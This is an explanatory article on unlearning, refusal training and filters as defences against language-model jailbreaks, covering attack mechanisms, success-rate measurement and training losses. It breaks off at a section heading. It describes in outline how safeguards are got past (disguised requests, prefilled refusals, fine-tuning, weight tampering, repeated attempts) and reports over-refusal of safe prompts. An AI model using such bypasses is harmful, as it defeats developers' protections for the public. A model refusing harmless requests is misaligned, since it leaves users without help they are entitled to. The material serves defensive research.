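# Unlearning as a defence against jailbreaks, compared with refusal training and filters

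## What a jailbreak is and how defences are scored

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word (a "token"). It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, including virology papers and security manuals. A capable model therefore picks up some knowledge that could help a person make a weapon or break into a computer network, and developers try to keep it from revealing that knowledge. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give help that its developer meant it to withhold.

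Developers have three main ways to prevent this. Refusal training uses examples or preferences to teach a model to decline harmful requests. A filter is a separate check that blocks or changes a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it can no longer produce chosen knowledge. Unlearning is attractive because no prompt can extract knowledge that a model lacks. It is less clear whether this holds in practice and how much unlearning harms legitimate users. The answers depend heavily on who is attacking and how researchers score the defence.

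### Why a model trained to decline still answers

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave an early formal definition of a jailbreak. The attacker starts with a request that the model declines and submits an altered version through an ordinary chat window. The attack succeeds if the reply is on topic for the original request, even if it is inaccurate.

Wei and colleagues traced jailbreaks to two causes. The first, competing objectives, arises because developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and decline harmful requests, and an input can set these goals against one another. The second, mismatched generalisation, arises because a model learns from a far broader range of text than its safety training covers, so it may be able to process a request in a form it was never trained to decline. They tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which are long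 superseded, but their argument was about training methods in general. They expected competing objectives to persist in larger models and mismatched generalisation possibly to worsen. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for failure as insufficiently understood.

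In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, and 96.1% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then gave the version without safety training the first words of a refusal to continue. With the most effective opening, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Safety training can therefore look successful while changing little beyond the first few tokens. A token-by-token comparison suggested that this had happened, since the models with and without safety training differed sharply at the start of a harmful answer and much less further in. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a recent paper on defences, still treats this shallowness as normal in current models, though it cites the 2024 result as support.

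### Where a defence can act, and against whom

Filters act on the request and the finished answer, refusal training acts on the model's willingness to comply, and unlearning acts on its knowledge. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly different division, between system-level defences, which add checks around an unchanged model, and model-level defences, which alter the model itself. That distinction matters most when an attacker has more access to the model than a chat window provides.

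When users have only chat access, every defence stays in force, because the provider runs the filter and holds the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, point out that a filter can be enough here even though the knowledge remains in the weights, since users see only the outputs. However, they assumed that users ask plain questions and don't attempt a jailbreak, so their study provides little evidence about resistance to attack.

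Some providers also sell a service that lets customers fine-tune a model on their own examples. The provider can keep its filter running, but refusal training is much more vulnerable to fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues raised the harmful-answer rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. Unlearning has the advantage that a provider can apply it after the customer's fine-tuning, just before the model goes into service, as Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *The WMDP Benchmark*.

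An attacker who has the weights can run the model privately without the filter, which is a separate program. The effects of refusal training, unlearning and pretraining data filtering (removing dangerous documents before a model is first trained) remain in the weights. But the attacker can tamper with the model by changing its weights or its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes as it reads and writes). Li and colleagues acknowledge that their unlearning work does not address an attacker who teaches an open model the removed material again. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence on AI risks, found misuse harder to prevent and trace when a model's weights are public.

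### The measures

The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts judged to have obtained the forbidden content. Mazeika and colleagues write it, for one kind of harmful behaviour, as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i), y)$$

where the $x_i$ are $N$ attack inputs, $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer to each, $y$ is the behaviour sought, and $c$ is a judge that returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better for the defender. Their benchmark, HarmBench, supplies 510 harmful behaviours and a trained classifier to act as judge. Of these, 200 are self-contained text requests, which HarmBench calls standard behaviours; the rest involve copyright, added context or images. The topics run from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment and misinformation, and that breadth causes trouble for unlearning, because much of it calls for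 no special knowledge.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, measures knowledge directly. It contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing scores 25%. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, so Li and colleagues could publish the test without revealing the dangerous knowledge itself. As a check, they held back 122 especially sensitive biology questions, and models scored about the same on those as on the public set. In their reading, a model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one that scores high may still lack the reasoning to put the pieces together.

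A model can have a low ASR and still score highly on WMDP, because the WMDP test doesn't use written answers. It compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest. Suppose that, for every WMDP question, a model puts 97% of its probability on the first word of a refusal, 1.5% on the correct letter and 0.5% on each of the other three. When asked to write an answer, it would almost always refuse, so its ASR would be close to zero, but it would score 100% on WMDP. Refusal training can produce a model like this, so a low ASR alone doesn't show that a model has lost the knowledge. A model can also have a high ASR with chance-level WMDP accuracy, since it can still write things like abusive messages on request.

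Both figures can also improve because the model has become less capable overall. *Eraser* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), an early paper on unlearning as a jailbreak defence, found that making a model forget random text also protected it against jailbreaks, but harmed its general performance. Researchers therefore report general ability as well. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge across many subjects, some of which (virology, computer security) are close enough to the WMDP topics to show whether unlearning has removed too much. MT-Bench tests conversation and instruction-following over several turns, with another language model scoring the answers. The scores depend on which model is used, and *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which used a newer version of GPT-4, warned that it tended to give lower scores than earlier evaluations had reported.

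The remaining drawback is over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke, and 200 contrasting unsafe prompts to catch models that answer everything. A 2023 version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%.

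### Why success rates from different studies do not compare

An ASR of 5% in one paper and 15% in another may describe equally good defences, partly because ASR depends on the judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran one automated attack on two older Llama models, gave the same answers to eight commonly used judges, and got ASRs from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge scored answers from 1 to 5. Counting a 3 or above as a success gave 4.6%, and counting only a 5 gave 1.3%. All eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 answers, and they disagreed on 112. But those 112 included 39 of the 48 answers that the human annotator (one of the authors) had marked as real successes. When a defence works well and successes are rare, contested answers make up most of the ASR.

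Judges also err in different directions. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared automated verdicts with human majority votes on 596 answers. The HarmBench classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of those it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models acting as judges caught between 6% and 65%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy fell to near chance on answers produced under attack. That result needs careful interpretation because the researchers sent people only answers that a first automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the obvious refusals that judges get right.

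Using one judge throughout does not remove the problem. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out the arithmetic. If a share $\alpha$ of answers is truly harmful, the expected ASR is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. In their example two models each give harmful answers half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, yet one model shows an ASR of 60% and the other 46%, because the judge's mistakes fall on different sides. This bears directly on unlearning. A refusal-trained model that withstands an attack writes a refusal, whereas Li and colleagues' unlearned model wrote gibberish, and there is no reason to expect a judge to err equally often on the two.

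Measured success also depends on the number of tries. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) separates the average success rate over $N$ attempts from the share of goals for which any of the $N$ attempts succeeds. The gap can be large. If a single try works with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ independent tries works with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, so a 1% chance becomes 98% after 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues took the figure of 392 from a published comparison in which one attack got 392 tries per request and its rival got one. The reported ASRs were 89% and 31%, respectively. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) states that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when given 10 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance, that would be roughly 7% per attempt.

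Scores also depend on the choice of requests and attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of ten supposedly forbidden prompts about political activity from a well-known study clearly broke the provider's policy. Mazeika and colleagues found that no attack worked uniformly well across models, so a defence tested only against weak attacks will look strong. The permitted length of the answer could also change the ASR by up to 30% under the word-matching judges used in earlier work.

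Two of the papers most relevant to unlearning report percentages that have no common scale. Lu and colleagues counted an answer as a success if GPT-3.5 rated its harmfulness above 2 out of 5, and for one of their four attacks they kept the worst of five answers. Zhang and colleagues used a different set of requests and the HarmBench classifier. Comparisons within a single study are much safer if each defence is tested with the same attacks and judge, although the results can still be distorted if the judge makes more errors on some defences than on others.

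### The argument for unlearning

Lu and colleagues argue that filters and further safety training both leave the harmful knowledge in the model, so each new kind of attack can bring it back out and the developer has to patch again. Zhang and colleagues observe that jailbreaks vary without limit, but the answers they extract draw on much the same knowledge. Unlearning therefore only has to remove that shared knowledge, while refusal training has to recognise a harmful request in whatever form it arrives. Li and colleagues conclude that an unlearned model is safer "even if" someone jailbreaks it, because it lacks the knowledge to produce a useful answer.

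If they are right, a successfully unlearned model should have a low ASR against attacks its developers never anticipated, WMDP accuracy near 25%, and MMLU, MT-Bench and XSTest results close to the original model's. The argument holds only if the knowledge is gone, but ASR and WMDP accuracy would also be low if it were merely hard to reach. Li and colleagues themselves note that a model may retain knowledge and decline to show it.

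Unlearning also requires the harm to depend on knowledge that a developer can separate from the rest. That is plausible for the specialised steps of weapons work, but much less so for harassment or propaganda, which draw on ordinary fluency. Zhang and colleagues stretch "harmful knowledge" to cover anything that goes into a harmful answer, even a racist joke, so their claim is considerably more ambitious than Li and colleagues'. Even when the knowledge is separable, virologists and network defenders need much of what an attacker needs, so Li and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users.

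## How unlearning, refusal training and filters work

Refusal training and unlearning both change a model's weights by gradient descent, while a filter leaves them unchanged. In gradient descent, developers choose a loss, a number that is high when the model behaves in a way they don't want. A program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, adjusts the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this many times. The two training methods differ mainly in what goes into the loss, which determines which parts of the model's knowledge the training is likely to change.

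Most unlearning losses add two terms. One is computed on a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should unlearn, and the other on a retain set, which contains examples it should handle as before. A constant, usually written $\alpha$, sets the balance between the two terms.

### Refusal training

The simplest version is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. The loss is

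$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta(y_s \mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is a harmful request, $y_s$ is a safe refusal, $P_\theta(y_s \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that refusal, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the examples. The loss is zero if the model is certain to give the refusal and grows as the refusal becomes less likely. A model trained on this term alone may start to decline harmless requests too, so developers add a term of the same form for helpful answers to ordinary requests. For *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o write refusals to 100 harmful requests and mixed in 1,000 ordinary conversations. They included no jailbreaks.

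The harmful answer appears nowhere in this loss. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the request and the tokens before it:

$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_i P_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

If refusal training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.6 to 0.001, the whole answer becomes 600 times less likely, even if the probabilities of the later tokens don't change. But if something gets the model past the first token, the rest of the answer is as likely as it was before the training. The shallow safety training that Qi and colleagues found can arise in this way.

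Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, and it gives a rough check on how far the effects of refusal training extend. A perplexity of 2 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a coin toss. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on refusals raised the perplexity of prepared harmful answers only from 1.96 to 2.12 for Mistral-7B and from 1.80 to 1.82 for Llama-3.1-8B, two small open models. These small increases are consistent with a change confined mostly to the opening words.

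Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) brings the harmful answer into the loss. Each training example has a request $x$, a preferred answer (the refusal $y_s$) and a rejected one (the harmful answer $y_h$). The loss compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original, the reference model. For any answer $y$, let

$$r(y) = \log P_\theta(y \mid x) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

This number is positive if the answer has become more likely than it was in the original model, and negative if it has become less likely. The loss is

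$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_s) - r(y_h)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Only the gap between $r(y_s)$ and $r(y_h)$ matters. Training can widen it by making the refusal more likely, the harmful answer less likely, or both. Making the refusal more likely can widen it only so far, because a probability can't rise above 1, but the logarithm of the harmful answer's probability can fall without limit.

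The constant $\beta$ controls how wide the gap must grow before the training push becomes weak. The strength of the push is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta \times \text{gap})$, which starts at 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, it drops to 0.12 once the gap reaches 2, when the probability of the refusal relative to the harmful answer has grown by a factor of about 7. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap has to reach 20, a factor of nearly 500 million, before the push is equally weak. A small $\beta$ therefore tends to make harmful answers much less likely than a large one does.

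Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, used direct preference optimisation (DPO) as their example of ordinary safety training. GPT-4 wrote questions from the documents that accompany the WMDP benchmark, and the model was trained to favour one of 80 stock refusals over the correct answer. DPO penalises particular answers, but it does not train the model to lose the facts behind them.

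### Unlearning by lowering the probability of answers

In principle, the cleanest way to make a model forget something is to train a new one without the relevant documents. That is usually far too expensive, so *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the practical aim as fine-tuning the existing model until it behaves as if it had been trained without them.

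Gradient ascent is the most direct attempt. A model originally learns a text by lowering the loss $-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)$, and gradient ascent runs the same procedure with the sign reversed. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

over the forget set, which makes each answer $y$ less and less likely. The idea is that if descent taught the material, ascent should undo the lesson. However, the model has usually learned a great deal since, and other knowledge now shares the same weights. In a 2026 survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude that ascent doesn't retrace the original path at all. It takes the weights somewhere new and leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

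Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability can fall forever. If a token has probability $p$, the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the token's internal score (its logit) is $1-p$, which rises from 0.1 when the token is 90% likely to 0.99 when it is 1% likely. The training therefore pushes hardest on answers that the model has already stopped giving, and keeps changing the weights needlessly.

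Zhang, Lin and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. They tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark built on 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. Because the authors don't exist, researchers can train a model on them, have it unlearn some, and compare it with a model that was never trained on those. When the task was to forget 1% of the material, gradient ascent came closest to the comparison model at the sixth training step and then deteriorated sharply. On larger tasks, the model's general usefulness quickly fell to zero and it wrote gibberish.

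One remedy, used by Lu and colleagues, is to cap the forget term by replacing it with $\max(0, \gamma + \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}})$, which becomes zero once the harmful answers are improbable enough, while the rest of the training continues. They also found that after plain gradient ascent on harmful answers, Llama 2 could no longer list the everyday uses of a common chemical mentioned in one of those answers. To prevent this, they extracted the things named in the harmful answers, generated harmless questions about them, and trained the model to keep answering as the original did. Another loss term preserved the original model's refusals.

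Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) makes the push fade by itself. Zhang, Lin and colleagues started from DPO and deleted the preferred answer. If $r$ now stands for $r(y_h)$, the logarithm of the harmful answer's new probability divided by its original one, the loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\log \sigma(-\beta r)$$

The gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $\beta$ and by a weight, $\sigma(\beta r)$. Before training, the new and original probabilities are equal, so $r = 0$, the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$ and the weight is 0.5. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training cuts the harmful answer's probability to about two billionths of its original value, then $r = -20$ and $\sigma(-\beta r) = \sigma(2) = 0.88$. The loss is now 0.13 and the weight is 0.12, so further training on this example has little effect.

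| $r$ | Harmful answer's probability, relative to the original | NPO loss | NPO weight | Gradient-ascent weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1 |
| −20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.13 | 0.12 | 1 |
| −50 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.007 | 0.007 | 1 |

The published formula multiplies the loss by $2/\beta$. This doubles the weight, to 1 at the start and 0.24 at $r = -20$, so NPO starts out identical to gradient ascent and then weakens. It weakens more slowly when $\beta$ is smaller. With $\beta = 0.01$, the weight in the simpler version falls only from 0.5 to 0.45 at $r = -20$, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simplified model, Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that the distance from the model's original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

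The fading weight explains why NPO is more stable, but has little bearing on how thoroughly it removes knowledge. As *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) notes, NPO doesn't specify what the model should answer instead. The probabilities of all possible continuations of a text must add up to 1, so any probability one answer loses goes to others. Shankar and colleagues describe a "squeezing effect" in which much of it goes to paraphrases that carry the same information. The tests on TOFU can't settle how serious this is for dangerous material, because the model learned the invented authors from a short round of fine-tuning, whereas knowledge of virology comes from many overlapping documents.

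Developers rarely use NPO alone. Zhang, Lin and colleagues got their best results by adding a retain term, which they suspect preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes specific facts. Zhang, Yang and colleagues added both a retain term and the refusal loss from supervised fine-tuning, and called the combination Safe Unlearning. Their method is partly refusal training because a model that has unlearned its harmful answers still needs a way to respond to harmful requests.

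### Unlearning by redirecting activations

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains that, unlike NPO, the remaining unlearning methods act on the model's internal activations. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model computes for every token and passes to the next layer. If the numbers for dangerous text become meaningless partway through the layers, the later layers receive no useful information.

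Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP, does this in the following way. The developer picks a layer $\ell$, draws a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ once at the start, and chooses a large number $c$. The forget term pulls the activations of dangerous text towards the fixed point $c\mathbf{u}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\left\| M_\theta(x_f) - c\,\mathbf{u} \right\|_2^2$$

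where $M_\theta(x_f)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for a token in forget-set text. The retain term holds the activations of harmless text $x_r$ where they were in the original, frozen model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}\left\| M_\theta(x_r) - M_{\text{frozen}}(x_r) \right\|_2^2$$

The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$. An earlier version of the method, CUT, took the difference between the model's activations for two prompts, one describing it as a novice in a subject and the other as an expert, and pushed its activations for dangerous text towards the novice. RMU uses a random direction instead.

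The forget set consisted of documents on the dangerous subjects, such as biology papers, and contained none of the WMDP questions. Li and colleagues wanted the model to forget a whole field after training on a limited sample of it, which is harder than deleting known sentences. They had prepared retain sets on neighbouring subjects, but found that training on those retaught the model the unlearned material, so they used general Wikipedia text instead. They didn't unlearn chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would justify the damage to general ability.

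How well RMU works depends on the scale $c$ and the choice of layer. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, show mathematically that steering activations to a random point lowers the model's confidence in every next token, which produces wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found that RMU works less well in middle and later layers. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, sets the target's length in proportion to that of the original activation instead of using the same length everywhere, according to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025).

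The failures of NPO and RMU look quite different to a user. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) gives sample answers about an invented geology writer from Karachi. After NPO, the model wrote a fluent paragraph that placed her in Tokyo. After RMU, it wrote a nonsense word and then the letters "sb" over and over.

RMU can't remove knowledge held in the weights above layer $\ell$. Both terms of its loss measure activations at layer $\ell$, which depend only on the weights up to that layer, so gradient descent leaves the later weights unchanged. Below layer $\ell$, training rewards the model for telling dangerous text from harmless text and disrupting only the former. Łucki and colleagues similarly report that once RMU's model detects a hazardous context, it adds persistent noise to the signal that runs through the layers. The unlearned model therefore contains something like a detector,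 which must retain some information about the subject.

Circuit breaking, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, is a close relative. They wanted to interrupt the model while it is producing a harmful answer, whatever request led to it. Their version, representation rerouting, pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original direction instead of towards a random one:

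$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\cos\!\left(M_{\text{orig}}(x_h),\, M_\theta(x_h)\right)\right)$$

The cosine is 1 if the new activation for harmful text $x_h$ points the same way as the original and 0 if the two are at right angles. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so at 90 degrees the loss is zero and the push stops. An activation that has turned by 60 degrees still gives a loss of 0.5. This loss has no constant like RMU's $c$, which needs careful tuning. The retain term is much like RMU's, but its weight rises during training, from zero at the start to the same as the rerouting term's by the end.

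The choice of training examples matters as much as the formula. A model with good refusal training rarely enters the state that circuit breaking needs to disrupt. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from many of their harmful examples and kept the answers, so that the training affected the writing of harmful text but not refusals. The retain set included ordinary conversations, extra refusals for Llama 3, and the XSTest prompts. Including XSTest should reduce over-refusal, but it also means that these models' XSTest scores partly measure performance on their training data.

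Zou and colleagues argue that this approach doesn't depend on the attack, because developers only have to cover a well-defined set of harmful outputs, not every input that might lead to them. Others make the same argument for unlearning, and it has the same weakness. It requires examples that represent the harmful outputs well, and it assumes that all the ways of expressing them produce similar activations. The method changes how the model handles those activations but has no step to erase the facts a harmful answer would use. A virology fact that appears in both harmful and harmless text should survive, because the retain term protects it in the harmless setting.

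### Filters

A filter makes a separate decision about a piece of text. For an input filter with a score $C(x)$ and a threshold $\tau$, the system's reply to a request $x$ is

$$\text{reply}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{refusal} & \text{if } C(x) \ge \tau \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's ordinary answer. An output filter waits for $f(x)$ and scores that, with or without the request beside it. Lowering $\tau$ blocks more attacks and more legitimate users. Because the threshold sits outside the model, the developer can change it in a moment, whereas a change to refusal training or unlearning requires more training.

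The crudest filter is a keyword list, which blocks any text that contains a forbidden word. It takes almost no compute, and anyone can inspect it. However, if "coke" is on the list, the filter blocks questions about the drink as well as the drug, and it misses any request that avoids the listed words.

A prompted model is much more flexible. The developer gives a general language model a description of the forbidden topic and asks whether the text falls under it, so the developer can change the policy by rewriting the description. However, every request needs an extra model call before the main model has written anything. An attacker may also write text to mislead the filter, which is itself a language model and can have weaknesses similar to those of the model it protects.

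A trained classifier learns from labelled examples which requests to block. A common design converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trains a small program to turn the embedding into a probability that the request should be blocked. This is fast, but it requires examples of both requests to block and requests to allow. In *ICCU*, Pan and Wang (2026) could train a simple classifier for TOFU but not for WMDP, which provided no labelled set of harmless questions to train on. They also warn that keyword lists and classifiers often become much less reliable when someone rephrases or translates a request.

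Pan and Wang's own system combines two of these designs. It groups the forbidden examples by topic and has a language model write a readable rule for each group. When a request arrives, the system quickly compares embeddings and lets the request through if it is far from every group. Otherwise, a language model reads the nearest rules and decides whether one applies. The comparison saves money, and the second check lets through harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. The system can also put the rules and the request into a single call that produces both a verdict and a candidate answer, and it discards the answer if the verdict is to refuse.

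Some filters change the request instead of blocking it. For example, Lu and colleagues describe RA-LLM, which repeatedly deletes parts of a request to try to break the disguise around a harmful one, so that the model's own refusal training can take effect. This helps only if the model would refuse the undisguised request.

A filter's position affects what it has to recognise. An input filter can stop a request before the main model uses any computing time on it, but it has to recognise harmful requests however they are disguised. An output filter checks the answer the attacker would receive. Jailbreaks extract similar answers, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues give as a reason for unlearning, and this similarity is an equally good reason to filter outputs. However, the system must either hold back the answer until the check is complete or risk showing part of a harmful one. An output filter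 can also miss harmful content if the answer is disguised.

### What counts as unlearning

Researchers draw the lines between these families in different places, and DPO is the clearest example. Zhang, Yang and colleagues classify a method as unlearning if it makes harmful answers much less probable, and DPO meets that standard when $\beta$ is small. With a small $\beta$, the perplexity of harmful answers under Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.80 to 1.38 million, while with a large $\beta$ it rose only to 2.71. Łucki and colleagues instead treat DPO as safety training and use it as the baseline against which they judge unlearning.

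Those perplexities are also too high to be explained by missing knowledge. Llama 3.1 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so a model that gave every token equal probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. A model trained on English but not on the dangerous material would score far lower. A perplexity of 1.38 million means that the model gives the harmful text a lower probability than random guessing would, so its weights must still encode something that distinguishes that text and makes it less likely. The same is true of circuit breaking, at 1.95 million, and Safe Unlearning, at 1.73 million. RMU's figure of about 31,500 is below the level for random guessing and fits its design, which replaces the signal with noise. The standard that Zhang, Yang and colleagues use therefore measures avoidance at least as much as forgetting, though this doesn't mean that the defences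 are weak.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists circuit breaking (representation rerouting) twice, as one of eight ways to unlearn biology and among models tuned to refuse harmful requests. In the first case, the researchers trained the model on biology papers. In the second, they took an existing model that its developers had trained to resist harmful requests in general. Another method, TAR, also appears in both lists. For methods like these, the labels "unlearning" and "refusal training" describe the training examples and the purpose more than the mechanism.

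Methods that leave the model's weights unchanged are the most sharply disputed. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) train a small classifier to spot requests about the forbidden topic. When it finds one, the system adds noise to the request's embeddings before the main model processes them, changing only the first number in each token's embedding. They set the strength of the noise by repeatedly trying slightly stronger and weaker versions and moving towards the one that gives the behaviour they want, such as random guessing on a multiple-choice test.

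They defend calling the method unlearning by defining the term through outputs. A model has unlearned material, in what they call a weak sense, if its answers match those of a model that never saw it. They reject a stock refusal for this reason, since a model that had never read about a topic would be unlikely to answer every question on it with the same prepared sentence. Łucki and colleagues reply that the core of the system is a detector in front of an unchanged model, just like a safety filter, and that choosing suitable noise only disguises the refusal. The defence then depends on the small classifier. On security, Łucki and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a WMDP score near 25% from such a system shows that the classifier detected the questions, not whether the model could have answered them.

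Several other methods have the same structure. *GUARD* (2025) begins with a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a frozen model. *In-Context Unlearning* (2023) relies on examples placed in the prompt and requires no fine-tuning. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) explains that those examples are deliberately mislabelled, and objects that making a model answer incorrectly isn't true forgetting. Pan and Wang present their refusal rules as unlearning, though one of the two ways to run them is explicitly a filter. If unlearning means changing a trained model, all of these methods are filters, and they leave the knowledge in the weights intact.

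Under stricter definitions, successful unlearning depends on what remains inside the model. Łucki and colleagues hold that unlearning has failed if there is any way to recover substantial accuracy on the targeted material without changing the weights, or by training the model on unrelated data. Shankar and colleagues distinguish three depths of unlearning: the model stops giving the answers, its internal traces of the knowledge weaken, or it becomes equivalent to a model trained without the material. They consider only the third adequate for hazardous knowledge, and conclude that none of the methods they reviewed achieves it.

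Even that standard has a gap, because removing information from a model's weights doesn't guarantee that it won't appear in the outputs, and suppressing it in the outputs doesn't guarantee that it has left the weights (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*). Developers can remove identifiable documents before training, but they can't identify every pattern from which a model might reconstruct the contents. For example, a model trained without any copyrighted picture of Spider-Man might still draw something that resembles him. Similarly, filtering pretraining data removes the documents on a dangerous subject, but a capable model may be able to work out part of what they contained from the ordinary science that remains.

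## Benchmark experiments that set unlearning against refusal training

If unlearning removes the knowledge that all jailbreaks draw on, it should protect a model even against requests and attacks that were not in its training, while refusal training should protect mainly against those that were. At least six groups of researchers have tested this by training copies of an open model in different ways and attacking each copy. Unlearning did much better in some experiments, and the two methods performed almost equally in others. In one, a simple form of unlearning did worse than preference training. All the models had 32 billion weights or fewer and were far less capable than the leading systems of 2026.

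### New wordings and a new attack

Lu and colleagues made the early case for unlearning in 2024 with a method called Eraser. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to forget answers to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used public list. The answers came from a different model that had no safety training, on the theory that any two answers to the same question overlap enough for one to substitute for the other. They surrounded each request with random text so that the model would not learn to react only to the bare request. Under a fixed-template attack, the attack success rate was 0.57% with the random text and 3.84% without it.

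The main comparison for unlearning was a copy of the original model fine-tuned to refuse jailbreaks. Its training data included every prompt that succeeded when three attacks were run on the original model. The data excluded a fourth attack, which relies on persuasion.

The two methods were about equal on the three familiar attacks. Both had an ASR of 2.88% under AutoDAN, an automated attack. Under GCG, another automated attack, the ASR was 9.61% for refusal training and 8.26% for Eraser. They differed more on the persuasion attack, which succeeded 67.30% of the time against the original model, 13.65% after refusal training and 8.84% after Eraser. Refusal training therefore carried over to a new attack quite well, though less well than unlearning. The gap widened on 417 reworded requests, to 17.98% for refusal training and 8.15% for Eraser, but these requests covered the same 139 topics as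 the training data, so the results don't show how either method handles new topics.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the harmful content of the forget set mattered. Gradient ascent on random strings of tokens cut the ASR under the fixed-template attack from 19.61% to 5.38%, but it also lowered average accuracy on seven tests of general ability from 63.59% to 61.65%. When they added the terms that preserve general ability and refusals, accuracy recovered to 63.61% and the ASR returned to 19.03%. The full method with real harmful answers had an accuracy of 63.76% and an ASR of only 0.57%, which suggests that the harmful content did matter. Refusal training lowered accuracy to 61.31%, slightly below the model trained on random strings alone, so part of its protection may have come from similar damage to general ability.

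### New requests

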